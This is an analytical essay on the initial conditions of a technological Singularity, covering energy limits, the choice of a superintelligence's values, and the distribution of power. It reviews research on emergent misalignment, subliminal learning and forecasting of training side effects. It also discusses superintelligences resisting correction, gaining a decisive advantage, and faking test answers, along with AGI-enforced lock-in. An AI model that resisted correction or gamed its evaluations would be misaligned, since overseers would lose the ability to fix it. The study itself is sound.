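IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* lists data centres and electric vehicles among the reasons electricity demand grew in 2025. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that AI used 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, although their figures appear to include all data centres. They expect AI to use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050 if its use keeps growing by 15 per cent a year. That date looks early even on their own figures. Their growth rate for total electricity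 use is 2.9 per cent a year, and at these two rates AI would catch up in the late 2050s.

The growth could become much faster if machines took over human work. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used official tables of what 402 American industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast the economy could grow by reinvesting its output if robots and AI could do everything that workers do. He found that it would double about once a year, even with no new technology beyond those machines. The number of workers now limits how many new factories are worth building, but an automated economy could build robots to run them.

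The change would start slowly, because today's economy makes few robots and most of its output is for consumers. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two years to double again. At the current growth rate of 2.9 per cent a year, doubling takes about 24 years. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, with doubling times closer to two years than one.

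Energy limits growth because building power stations takes energy. The **energy payback time** is how long a power source takes to generate as much energy as it took to make. If solar panels have a payback time of one year, an economy that runs on them needs about eight months to double, even if nothing else limits its growth.

In a more technical post, *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder looks for the shortest possible time. His panel is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year instead of decades. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, the system generates as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days. When he includes the energy and time needed to build the factories, the system can double every 16 days. All four of his designs double in about ten days to a month, even with 12-day delays at every stage of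 transport.

Nobody has built such a system. One of the battery's catalysts has worked for only a few hundred hours in tests, and the design needs it to last a year. Binder says robots and computer chips, which have long supply chains, might limit growth more than energy does. His figures therefore show how fast the energy supply would let an economy grow, not how fast it would grow. He thinks nanotechnology would face much the same limits if it had to store power overnight and send it over long distances, but that a system using all its power immediately, where it was generated, might double in several days.

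Vinge thought a hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours. If Binder is roughly right, the energy supply is very unlikely to double in that time. A superintelligence could improve its software very quickly, but at first it would have to run on the computers and power stations that already existed. It might use them more efficiently, or take over some that belonged to other people. The equipment in place at the start is therefore an initial condition that matters during a hard takeoff. People have some control over it, for example by deciding how many data centres to build and who can use them.

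This influence partly fades, because starting with ten times as much power brings every later limit forward by only about 3.3 doubling times. But one rival's lead over another can last much longer. Binder points out that if production doubles every year, a rival with a two-year head start produces four times as much, and keeps that advantage for as long as both grow at the same rate.

### Efficiency and new physics

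The most common objection to limits on growth is that people keep finding ways to do more with less. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Malani) describes the dispute as often between natural scientists, who stress that resources are finite, and economists, who expect productivity and substitution to relax the limits.

Murphy replies that efficiency has physical limits too. Electric motors already turn 80 to 90 per cent of their energy into motion. LED lamps are ten times as efficient as old-fashioned bulbs, but for white light they can improve only another threefold. He expects much less than a tenfold gain in most uses. Sandberg notes that computing has far more room for improvement, but adds that people often respond to efficiency by using more, and that many now leave their lights on because LEDs are so cheap to run.

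If every use of energy became a million times more efficient, this would provide 20 more doublings. They would last about 600 years at Murphy's rate of growth, but only 20 years for a society that doubles every year.

The objection is stronger if growth means something other than physical activity. Sandberg says that a big idea on a computer probably takes no more power than a small one. Murphy argues that even an economy of ideas must stop growing in money terms. If physical production stays fixed while the economy grows tenfold each century, food and energy shrink from half of all spending to 5 per cent after one century and 0.5 per cent after two. He thinks this is impossible because one person could then afford to buy all the food and energy and raise their price. This may limit an economy's size in money, but it doesn't limit how good its ideas can become. For example, mathematics could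 make valuable progress for two centuries without using more electricity each year.

New physics might remove these limits. Chalmers claims only that they hold if the accepted laws of physics are correct, and Sandberg wondered in 1997 whether posthumans might build "basement universes" with different constants of nature. Murphy notes that nobody has found a new source of energy in the past 50 years, but this is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could find.

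A new energy source would not remove the limits, however. On Earth it would still produce waste heat, and a source a million times as powerful as the Sun would add only 20 doublings. Endless exponential growth would require something more drastic, such as creating unlimited usable energy or travelling faster than light. Nielsen gave faster-than-light travel as an example of what physics very probably rules out. Nobody can prove that these things are impossible. People can decide how hard to look for new laws of physics before the Singularity, but the laws, whatever they turn out to be, are the same for every set of initial conditions.

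### What the limit leaves open

In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2012) measures a system's complexity by how much energy flows through each kilogram of it per second. His figures, in watts per kilogram, are at most about 0.01 for stars and galaxies, about 1 for plants, up to 10 for animals, about 300 for modern society and about 3,000 for jet aircraft. The figures generally rise over the history of the universe, so he regards the coming Singularity as one more step in a long series, no more important than earlier ones.

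Energy flow is a poor guide to what a superintelligence would be like. If complexity is measured by power per kilogram, a jet aircraft is 200 times as complex as a human brain, which uses about 15 watts per kilogram. A computer redesigned to do the same work with a tenth of the power would score only a tenth as high. Chaisson himself is sceptical about forecasting, and writes that thermodynamics "tells us what can happen and not what does happen".

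The energy supply therefore works much like the angular momentum deficit of a planetary system, which can rule out collisions without determining where any planet will go. The supply limits how large a civilisation can become and how fast it can grow, but has much less to do with who benefits. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If energy use also rose tenfold, and all of it came from fuel, the waste heat would warm the Earth by only about 0.1 degrees. There is plenty of energy for this, but a single government could use the same energy to run weapons factories. Binder expects the biggest constraints to be "political rather than physical".

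The energy supply is also a poor guide to what a superintelligence would want, because the Sun provides more than enough for any of the seven very different courses of action that Clemmensen imagined in 1998.

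## The values given to the first superintelligence

The Sun's energy output would support many different futures, so a superintelligence's choice among them would depend largely on its motives. Clemmensen thought this made forecasting hopeless because nobody could list or weigh the possible motives, but Bostrom thought it might make forecasting easier because people would help choose them.

### The track hypothesis

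In *Attractors and Values*, Bostrom (1997) first considered the possibility that every civilisation we could turn ours into would share a similar fate, which would leave us powerless to change the world in the long run. He contrasted this with a world where a few separate outcomes are possible. In his deliberately silly example, every civilisation like ours produces one of two religions, A or B, with roughly equal probability. Whichever appears inspires such zeal that it takes over the Earth, and its followers fill the cosmos with giant centrifuges that spin trillions of copies of a prayer. The timing and details vary, but the prayer depends only on which religion arose.

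He called such a course of development a **track**. A civilisation that has started along one is unlikely to leave it unless something major intervenes from outside. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, he applied the idea to superintelligence:

1. People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they can influence its values.
2. It will keep its most basic values.
3. Its technology will let it make the world conform to them.
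4. The world will therefore move towards the state that contains as much as possible of whatever it values.
5. Each value that influential people might plausibly hold at the time thus defines an attractor, and there may be few enough of these to list.

If the argument works, people can partly predict the outcome of a Singularity without predicting how it will unfold. Similarly, someone who releases a homing pigeon can't predict its route or where it will rest, but anyone who knows its home loft knows where to look for it that evening. Lorenz's fluid reaches the same attractor from almost any starting point, so where it starts makes no lasting difference. Under the track hypothesis, there are several attractors, and a choice made at the start determines which one is reached.

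In 1997 Bostrom suggested six candidate values for the first superintelligence: pleasure, the average of what people now wish they wanted, deep or pure consciousness, reproduction, practical goods such as safety and computing power, and annihilation. He included annihilation partly because it might happen without anybody wanting it.

Choosing a value is harder than it looks because, as he admitted in 1998, even people who know the value may not know which arrangement of matter would maximise it. In 1997 he had pointed out that people play golf because it is fun, and would have no reason to insist on it if direct brain stimulation were harmless and more fun. A superintelligence that valued fun might therefore get rid of golf courses, while one that valued golf might cover the planet with them. Today someone with either value would play golf, so the superintelligence's makers could easily confuse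 the two.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom turned the hypothesis into a practical problem. He asked whether people could engineer the initial conditions of an intelligence explosion to get the outcome they want, or at least an acceptable one. This is Vinge's advice applied mainly to one condition, the goals of the first superintelligence.

In 1998 Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would get unintended values only through a serious mistake, since nobody would choose to build, for example, a machine that wants to turn the universe into park benches. By the time he wrote *Superintelligence*, he was much less confident that makers would pass on the values they intended. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* sets out the book's premises in order to dispute them, and one is that a superintelligence would probably use the universe in ways that conflict with human values. Bostrom's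 reason, as Petersen (2016) summarises it in *Superintelligence as superethical*, is that different forces would have shaped its intelligence, so there is no special reason to expect it to share our goals.

### Can the makers choose the values?

AI companies already try to choose the values of their language models by writing down how a model should behave and then training it on examples. Much of this work is **fine-tuning**, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data. Researchers can therefore test whether small training choices have the intended effects, and whether anyone can foresee the side effects.

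The intended effects are fairly reliable. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 49 of these they had enough data to compare two training methods, and they trained four open models on each value separately. One method used 4,000 pairs of responses, in which one response clearly followed the value better than the other. The other used written examples of good behaviour. They then tested the models in 11,188 situations where two values recommended different actions. If training raised a model's score for following a value from a to a′, the effect was:

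G = (a′ − a)/(1 − a)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap to 1. Training on a value consistently moved the models towards it.

Training a model on one value also changes how it treats other values. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. The best-known case is **emergent misalignment**, which Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 after fine-tuning a safety-trained model to write insecure code. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model could then give harmful responses to unrelated prompts, including innocent ones such as "I am bored".

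Zhang and colleagues produced the same effect with answers from an online chemistry forum. They trained some models on the most upvoted answers and others on the most downvoted. The downvoted answers did more harm, but even the upvoted ones made the models broadly less aligned. Someone who had checked the upvoted answers for bad advice would probably have expected no harm.

The side effects were partly predictable. In most cases, the better a model learned the narrow data, the more misaligned it became. Zhang and colleagues varied the schedule of training on risky financial advice, looking for one that produced the same learning with less general harm, but none made a meaningful difference. They could also predict 20 to 50 per cent of the variation between test questions in how harmful the fine-tuned models' answers were, using the models' internal activity on each question before fine-tuning.

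Training data can also carry traits that no reader would notice. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered **subliminal learning**, which works as follows:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of numbers.
2. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers that remain.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

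The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing the same starting model. The same list of numbers may therefore change one model but not another, so the data alone don't determine what a training choice will do.

The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it with a common form of fine-tuning that adds a small adjustable part to a model and leaves the rest fixed. The transfer was strongest when that part was medium-sized, and it vanished when they retrained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of each conversation. In one set-up, they trained a model called Qwen with an opening line that identified it as ChatGPT. Tested with the same line, it mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers, up from 8.9 per cent before training. The figure was 13 per cent with no opening line and 0.9 per cent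 with Qwen's usual one.

A model may carry an internal trace of a trait that its answers don't show. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) used teacher models whose internal activity the researchers had pushed in a chosen direction. The student models always picked up that direction, even when their answers didn't show the trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that hidden transfer spreads among related traits and that the effects become more specific as training continues.

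### Forecasting what training will do

Someone choosing an AI's values needs to know before training whether strengthening one value will also strengthen others. Liu and colleagues compared five ways of predicting these side effects. Predictions based on how similar the values' written descriptions were had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real effects, where 0 means no relation. Predictions based on how the model's internal activity differed when it followed each value and when it didn't did much better, at 0.45, where the highest possible score for such a method was about 0.89. A committee that judges which values belong together by their wording is therefore close to guessing.

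They also found that the four models arranged the values in very similar ways, so measurements on one model may help with another. Models trained on a list of values tended to resist hostile users better when those values were more similar inside the model. Developers can measure this similarity before training, so they might choose a set of values that is more likely to last.

*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tested another method that examines the model's internals before training. In a task about a hidden preference for pandas, the method predicted a rate of 23.2 per cent, but the actual rate after training was 63.4 per cent. It got the direction of the change right but badly underestimated its size. Searching the data for keywords or related meanings predicted no change.

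The largest of these tests came in September 2026. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, fine-tuned 17 models on a total of 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of failure, such as flattering users or gaming a measure of success. Before training, a forecaster predicted whether a given dataset would significantly increase a given failure in a given model. The main score is the chance that the forecaster gives a higher rating to a case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

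Leading AI models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when Chen and colleagues simply asked them for a forecast. A more structured method scored 0.80. In this method, an AI auditor read the data and rated how strongly the data pushed towards each failure. A simple formula then combined these ratings with how common the failure was and how often the model already showed it. The formula relied mostly on the strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour, rather than on whether the data matched the particular failure.

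Chen and colleagues developed the method on the 12 weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using new datasets. People preparing for a Singularity would also have to forecast from weaker systems to stronger ones. But the gap between the two groups was tiny compared with the gap between any of these models and a superintelligence.

To see whether their forecasts were useful in practice, Chen and colleagues used them to remove suspect examples from ordinary chat data, then trained four models on the rest. On multiple-choice tests, training on the filtered data increased misalignment less than training on all of it. But this filtering didn't consistently beat removing the same number of examples at random, and in long simulated conversations its benefit was too small to be sure of.

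### Repairing a mistake

A poor choice of initial values would matter less if people could easily repair them later. Several researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses emergent misalignment. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested this by training one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, at regular intervals during training. Only 40 safe examples removed most of the misaligned answers, and the second round of risky advice hardly brought them back, so the repair appeared to last.

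Then they noticed that the safe answers in their data were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid repair largely disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again. They studied only one model, but in it a detail as trivial as answer length determined whether the treatment seemed to work. That is a reason to doubt that a disposition is secure just because it has survived one kind of test.

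Nobody can run these experiments on a superintelligence, and the results may not carry over. The researchers fine-tuned models that were already trained, usually with a few thousand examples, whereas a superintelligence's values might come from its whole training or from changes it made to itself. They also judged the models' values by their answers, and a system that understood the test could give the expected answers regardless of its actual values. The experiments do show that training choices have partly foreseeable effects on present systems, and that the effects people fail to foresee can be large.

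### Would a superintelligence keep its values?

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a superintelligence would of course not change its most fundamental values. The usual argument is that an agent judges any change to its values by the values it already has. For example, a machine that wants to prevent disease would judge it a mistake to rewrite itself to want to compose operas instead, because it could foresee that more people would fall ill. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher writing for IEET, a technology think tank, argued that a machine with human values would have a further reason to keep them, because people want advanced AI to keep human values and a machine that shared their values would want this too.

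The argument applies only to the values that an agent uses to judge its other values. As Bostrom noted in 1997, we can change our desires to fit higher-order desires (desires about what to want). An AI trained on dozens of values, with no clear order among them, might resolve conflicts between them by revising some, and its makers may not know which ones.

Even if the argument is correct and a superintelligence wants to protect its values, it may not be able to. Its values could drift in several ways. Yudkowsky warned in 1998 that the symbols in a goal can change meaning. A machine told to serve humans might keep the instruction word for word but come to count robots as humans. As a mind learns more, it must more often decide how an old concept applies to things its makers never imagined.

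Vinge saw a similar problem in growth itself. He thought a mind of fixed capacity would end up repeating itself after a few thousand years, so a mind that wants to live indefinitely must grow. He then asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown vast could have with the soul it originally was. He was thinking of immortal people, but his doubt also applies to machines. The doubt is weaker when applied to goals, because someone can lose all sympathy with their younger self and still want the same things.

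A superintelligence might also damage its values by accident while improving itself. To avoid this, it would have to predict how each change would affect what it wants. When Chen and colleagues asked models to forecast the effects of training on themselves, the models scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. These models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may have been bad at forecasting in general. A superintelligence should do far better. It could also test an improved version before handing over control, and restore an exact copy of the old one if something had gone wrong. It would be more likely to skip these precautions if it were in a race.

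If the values did last, they would resemble the slowly changing quantities that protect the inner planets, except that the superintelligence would have to actively maintain them. It would maintain mistaken values just as carefully as good ones. A machine whose goal was to make park benches would have the same reason to resist correction as one whose goal was to prevent disease. More secure values would therefore give people fewer chances to correct mistakes through feedback, so the outcome would depend more on getting the values right the first time.

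### Could it make the world conform?

In *Superintelligence*, the world follows one agent's values because that agent gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that nobody could stop it from doing as it pleased. Max More, another of Hanson's commentators in 1998, doubted that a single superintelligence could change the world alone. He expected it to need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Depending on these would delay a superintelligence more than stop it, unless others caught up in the meantime.

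If several superintelligences with different values compete, the world may not end up in the state that any of them is steering toward. They might compromise or fight. Bostrom raised the possibility that competition would favour those that valued reproduction, whatever their makers had wanted.

Vinge claimed that machines with strict built-in rules would lose to unrestricted rivals. If he was right, the most careful makers are the least likely to build the first superintelligence. Its values might still decide the outcome, but they would tend to be the values of whoever had taken the least care.

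This argument is stronger against rules than against values. A rule stops a machine from doing something it would otherwise do, whereas a machine that wants what its makers want needs less restraint. Wanting to prevent disease doesn't make a mind slower than wanting to build park benches. Choosing values still requires research and testing, and a rival could get ahead in that time. Some of the testing may take little computing time. In one comparison in *From Data to Behavior*, predicting the effects of training took less than a fifth of the computing time of the training itself. If that were true of far larger systems, a careful maker would lose less of its lead by predicting the effects before training.

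### Would chaos defeat a superintelligence too?

A superintelligence with lasting values and no rivals could still fail to shape the world if it couldn't foresee the results of its actions. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, examined chaos as a limit on what any intelligence, however great, could predict. In pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold at each collision. An error the width of an atom therefore grows to about 2 centimetres after 12 collisions, which is enough to change what the ball hits next.

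*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a paper from an AI conference, drew a much stronger conclusion. It treats intelligence as the ability to predict and plan, and uses a simple chaotic rule to show how little is left to gain. An object's position x, in metres, changes once a second:

x(next) = x² − 1.9

If someone measures the starting position to within a ten-billionth of a metre, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. Measuring it a million times more precisely extends this to 74 seconds, so each tenfold improvement adds only about four seconds. The paper concludes that machines with vastly more computing power than people might be only slightly better at controlling the future.

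It supports this with a chess test. The program Stockfish chose moves in 100 half-finished games, with limits on how many positions it could examine. It was no more likely to find one of the best moves when it examined about a billion positions than when it examined about eight million.

Small advantages can still be decisive. By the paper's own account, a player who finds a better move only 5 per cent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 per cent of games, and AlphaZero, a neural-network program, decisively beat Stockfish in a 1,000-game match. People face the same chaos as a superintelligence would, yet they build bridges and eradicate diseases by relying on the parts of the world that they can predict. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the predictable parts.

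The conclusion about control also assumes that the agent makes one forecast and then only watches. An agent that can observe and correct doesn't need to forecast far ahead, as the controllers of ISEE-3 showed. The paper's rule returns an object at about −0.966 to the same place, but any deviation nearly doubles every second. A forecast based on a single measurement to the nearest millimetre would last about 12 seconds. Once the object had come near −0.966, an agent that measured with the same precision and made a small correction every second could keep it close to that point indefinitely.

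An agent can also avoid having to predict a system by changing it. For example, someone who wants a pinball to end up in a particular hole could fit a channel between the bumpers. These methods work only where the agent can observe the system quickly enough and reach the parts it wants to move. They also work less well against an opponent, who can react to each correction. AI Impacts was right that chaos limits what a superintelligence could know, but that restricts what it could achieve much less than the 2020 paper suggests.

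If a superintelligence can steer in this way, the starting details of the world matter less. An agent that wants the object at −0.966 can bring it there whether it starts at 0.5 or 0.7, and an agent with a different goal could make the same object swing between 0.57 and −1.57 forever. What the object does then depends on the agent's goal and hardly at all on where the object started. Before the Singularity, people would therefore do better to work on the agent's goals than to arrange the world it starts in, provided that one agent ends up in control.

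## Who holds power and resources at the start

Who holds wealth, weapons and machines when a Singularity begins is one of its initial conditions. If a single agent takes control, its goals may matter much more than the world it starts in. But a Singularity could also leave several parties with power, and even a lone superintelligence will at first run on computers that somebody owns. People regularly change who holds power and resources through elections, taxes and mergers, but the change may not last. Sceptics about long-range planning expect **washing out**, in which the effect of a starting difference fades over time.

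### An urn and a switch

Two small models from probability theory show how a starting difference can last or fade.

A **Pólya urn**, named after the mathematician George Pólya, starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and keeps repeating this. If the first two draws are red, the urn holds three red balls and one blue, so 75 per cent are red. The next draw is red with probability 3/4, which raises the red share to 4/5, and blue with probability 1/4, which lowers it to 3/5. The expected share is:

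(3/4 × 4/5) + (1/4 × 3/5) = 3/4

The same reasoning applies to every later draw, so the expected final share of red is still 75 per cent. The actual share moves around at first and then settles, because each new ball changes it less as the urn fills. The first draw changes the share by about 17 percentage points, but a draw from an urn of a thousand balls changes it by at most a tenth of a point. If the first two draws are red, red ends up in the majority seven times out of eight.

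Early luck has this much influence only because the urn starts nearly empty. If it started with 50 balls of each colour, two red draws would raise the expected share of red to just 51 per cent.

Now suppose that two parties, A and B, compete to govern a country, and that whichever is in power has a 10 per cent chance of losing it at each election. Let a be the probability that A governs now if A governed at the start, and b the probability that A governs now if B did. After another election, a becomes 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a), which is 0.1 + 0.8a, and b becomes 0.1 + 0.8b. The difference between them has shrunk to 0.8 of its previous size. After 20 elections, the fraction that remains is:

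0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012

Party A then has a 50.6 per cent chance of being in power if it governed at the start and a 49.4 per cent chance if it didn't, so the effect of the starting difference has almost disappeared.

A society resembles the urn when an advantage helps its holder gain more of the same and nothing regularly takes it away. Invested wealth can work like this, and so can a messaging service that people join because their friends use it. A society resembles the switching model when power keeps changing hands for reasons unrelated to who had it first, such as deaths, lost wars and new inventions. Many societies combine the two, so a family fortune may grow for forty years and then pass to an heir who loses it.

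In the switching model, a difference lasts longer when a switch is less likely. With a 10 per cent chance of a switch at each step, the difference falls to 1 per cent of its original size in about 21 steps. With a 0.1 per cent chance, this takes about 2,300 steps.

### Keyboards and silver mines

Economists use the term **path dependence** when an outcome depends on the course of earlier events. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David gave the standard English keyboard as an example. Early typewriters jammed easily, partly because of which their makers chose the QWERTY layout. Firms then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. The layout stayed even after later machines no longer jammed in the same way. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which a rival layout, the Dvorak keyboard,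 made typists so much faster that the gain covered the cost of retraining them within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They criticised the design of the Navy's experiments and suspected that August Dvorak, who had patented the rival keyboard, was involved in them. They also cited a 1956 government study that found retraining typists on Dvorak was no better than giving them more practice on QWERTY.

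Both sides agree that QWERTY lasted, but they disagree about whether it kept out something much better. If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, historical accidents may last mainly where little is at stake, because a large enough improvement would give someone a reason to organise a change. This is less reassuring about power, because a ruling group would lose by giving up its position however much everyone else gained, whereas almost everyone would gain from a much better keyboard.

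In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell studied a much harsher starting condition. Under the mita, from 1573 to 1812, the Spanish colonial government forced more than 200 communities in the Andes to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts on either side of the mita's boundary and found that households inside it now consume about 25 per cent less. She traced this partly to land ownership. The government had discouraged large estates in mita districts because they would compete with the mines for workers. Outside the mita districts, large landowners had the influence to obtain roads, which still help people there sell their crops.

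The economist Morgan Kelly questioned the statistics behind many such studies in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). Neighbouring places tend to resemble each other, so a hundred villages in five clusters may provide little more evidence than five villages would. A test that treats them as a hundred independent cases makes the result look far more certain than it is. Kelly reanalysed more than two dozen published studies, replacing the historical variable with random numbers that were similar for nearby places. The random numbers often fitted modern conditions better than the real history did. Comparing districts along a boundary, as Dell did, reduces the risk of mistaking broad regional differences for effects of the mita, but neighbouring districts can still resemble each other for unrelated reasons.

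Persistence studies also have a selection problem that better statistics would not solve. Researchers usually choose cases in which an old difference seems to have had a lasting effect, and rarely write about colonial rules that had none. Even if every study were correct, together they would show that some starting conditions can last for centuries, but not how often this happens.

### How the switching could stop

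Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, concedes in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that human societies have always changed. It compares them to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in one slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, couldn't determine the next generation's values, and couldn't build institutions that would reliably carry out their wishes. Forethought thinks AI could remove all three obstacles. The result would be **lock-in**, a state of affairs that persists because nothing inside the system can or will change it.

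In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman had already worked out how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work that people can, might preserve an institution. In Forethought's version, a single dominant power wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely:

1. It builds an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it.
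2. It puts this AGI in charge of the country, or designs all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single disaster can destroy them all.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goal.

Forethought compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Two countries could enforce a treaty similarly if each could verify that the other's machines would uphold the treaty.

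In the switching model, each of these steps makes a switch less likely. Forethought expects other changes to do the same. Rulers might live indefinitely, or design citizens who approve of them. A society that had already made every important discovery would have no new inventions to upset the existing order.

Rulers wouldn't have to achieve all this at once. In a scenario Forethought calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government can secure its power for only ten years, but uses those years to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40. In the switching model, if the chance of a switch is 10 per cent in the first period and halves in each later one, about 65 per cent of the starting difference lasts forever. If the chance stays at 10 per cent while the periods double in length, the difference shrinks towards zero, although 20 periods would take more than ten million years. Permanent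 lock-in therefore requires the chance of a switch to fall from each period to the next, however long the periods are.

The plan's weakest step is the first, which requires the builders to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend. Present training methods can't guarantee that. Reloading the original AGI would show how it would apply the constitution to new situations, but not whether its builders would have agreed. *Weak point in “most important century”* describes its writer's main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy", even though he relies on lock-in to argue that this century may be decisive.

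Forethought estimates, from judgement rather than measurement, that events this century will remove about a third of the present variance in how good the long-run future will be, mostly through changes other than human extinction or AI takeover.

### Dividing up the stars

Lock-in can happen without a single ruler. If defending territory is much easier than attacking it (**defence-dominance**), several powers could each keep what they have. Castles and trenches gave defenders this advantage until attackers found ways round them. Forethought suggests that interstellar distances might make it permanent. Whoever first acquired a star system could then hold it indefinitely, so the final distribution of resources would depend heavily on the initial distribution, even if some owners later traded or gave away their stars.

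The method of allocating the stars would matter a great deal. Under "finders keepers", they would go to whichever groups could launch spacecraft first, and at an auction they would go to whoever was richest at the time. A method based on a principle of fairness could also do lasting harm if the principle was wrong. The decision might come soon after an intelligence explosion. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output could provide enough energy to send small probes to every star system in the Galaxy and to other galaxies too.

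*How to make the future better* warns that one country or company might seize the unclaimed resources of the Solar System. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so the owner could outgrow every rival without fighting and turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources.

Some writers expect existing wealth to determine who gets what. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* recounts the argument that once AI does all the work, nobody can get rich by working or by starting a business. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, everyone earns the same return, so each fortune keeps its share of the total.

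This would keep the shares fixed only if people also saved at the same rate. Suppose one fortune doubles every year, while another, ten times as large, grows by 90 per cent a year because its owner spends part of the return. The smaller fortune would catch up in about 45 years. In the long run, the people who saved the largest share of their returns would own the most, even if they started with little.

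Property rights might not survive. *On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that people will one day exchange shares in AI companies for galaxies, and attributes it to a lack of imagination about the future. A reply defends the idea as one possibility among many. An AI that pursued the moral good might redistribute all wealth, and a misaligned one would leave nobody with anything. But according to the reply, there is a strong possibility that AI will follow its company's written specification in the spirit the company intended, which could leave ownership as it was.

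*AI 2040*, a recent scenario from the AI Futures Project, is meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and can sell them. The rich buy many of these claims, so the distribution of wealth before AGI largely determines who owns the galaxies.

*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that this would happen only because people are free to sell: "Tradability is a design choice, not a law of nature". It compares the scenario to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s, when ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply. Within a decade, a few owners had gained control. It also argues that the inequality would affect lifespan as well as luxury, because people with more usable energy could live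 longer. Someone with a thousand galaxies might live a thousand times as long as someone with one.

The essay offers two remedies. One is to ban people from selling, leasing or borrowing against their share, much as the law stops people from selling themselves into slavery. The other is to allocate only the stars within 1,000 light years at first, and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell for a later decision. The first portion would cover about 1/2,500 of the area of the Galaxy's disc, so almost everything would stay open to correction. A reader pointed out that people could make copies of themselves to claim more in later rounds, and the author suggested counting a person's copies as one owner. Both remedies need someone to enforce them, and later allocations would not work if somebody had already taken the stars.

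### What the frontier selects

Hanson used that possibility to argue that the founders' wishes may hardly matter. In the July 1998 dispute, he offered his model of colonisation as a mathematical prediction, from first principles, of behaviour after a Singularity. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) assumes that colonists have varied or changeable values, that each colony makes its own decisions, and that nobody enforces property rights over empty star systems, so the first to arrive gets the star.

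Each colony builds up resources and then launches small craft, which Hanson calls seeds, towards other stars. If a colony launches N seeds, and it takes A of them for one to survive the journey on average, the number of new colonies it founds is:

G = N/A

Suppose that most colonies wait 100 years and launch 1,000 seeds, and that one seed in 500 survives. The average number of surviving seeds per colony, G, is then 2. A few colonies launch after 85 years, when they have the resources for only 600 seeds. Their G is 1.2, so they still multiply, and they gain 15 years on the others in every generation. Before long they reach every empty star first, leaving none for the colonies that waited. Colonies that launch even earlier can then overtake them in the same way. This stops only when G falls to 1 at the frontier.

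In this model, colonists at the frontier behave in much the same way whatever the first colonists wanted, so the frontier is an attractor. If the model applied to everything that mattered, deciding who should hold power at the start would be pointless.

But selection takes many generations. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists make short journeys and go through many generations along the way, whereas long-range settlement could involve only a few. If probes went directly from the Solar System to distant galaxies, as Forethought thinks possible, competition would have far less opportunity to change their descendants.

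Selection at the frontier also favours speed, but a group could match its rivals' speed and still use the stars behind the frontier quite differently. A civilisation devoted to music, for example, could send out its fastest probes first and build its concert halls later. How much energy it would have left depends on how much of a star's energy is worth using to make probes faster or more numerous, which Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) says is unclear.

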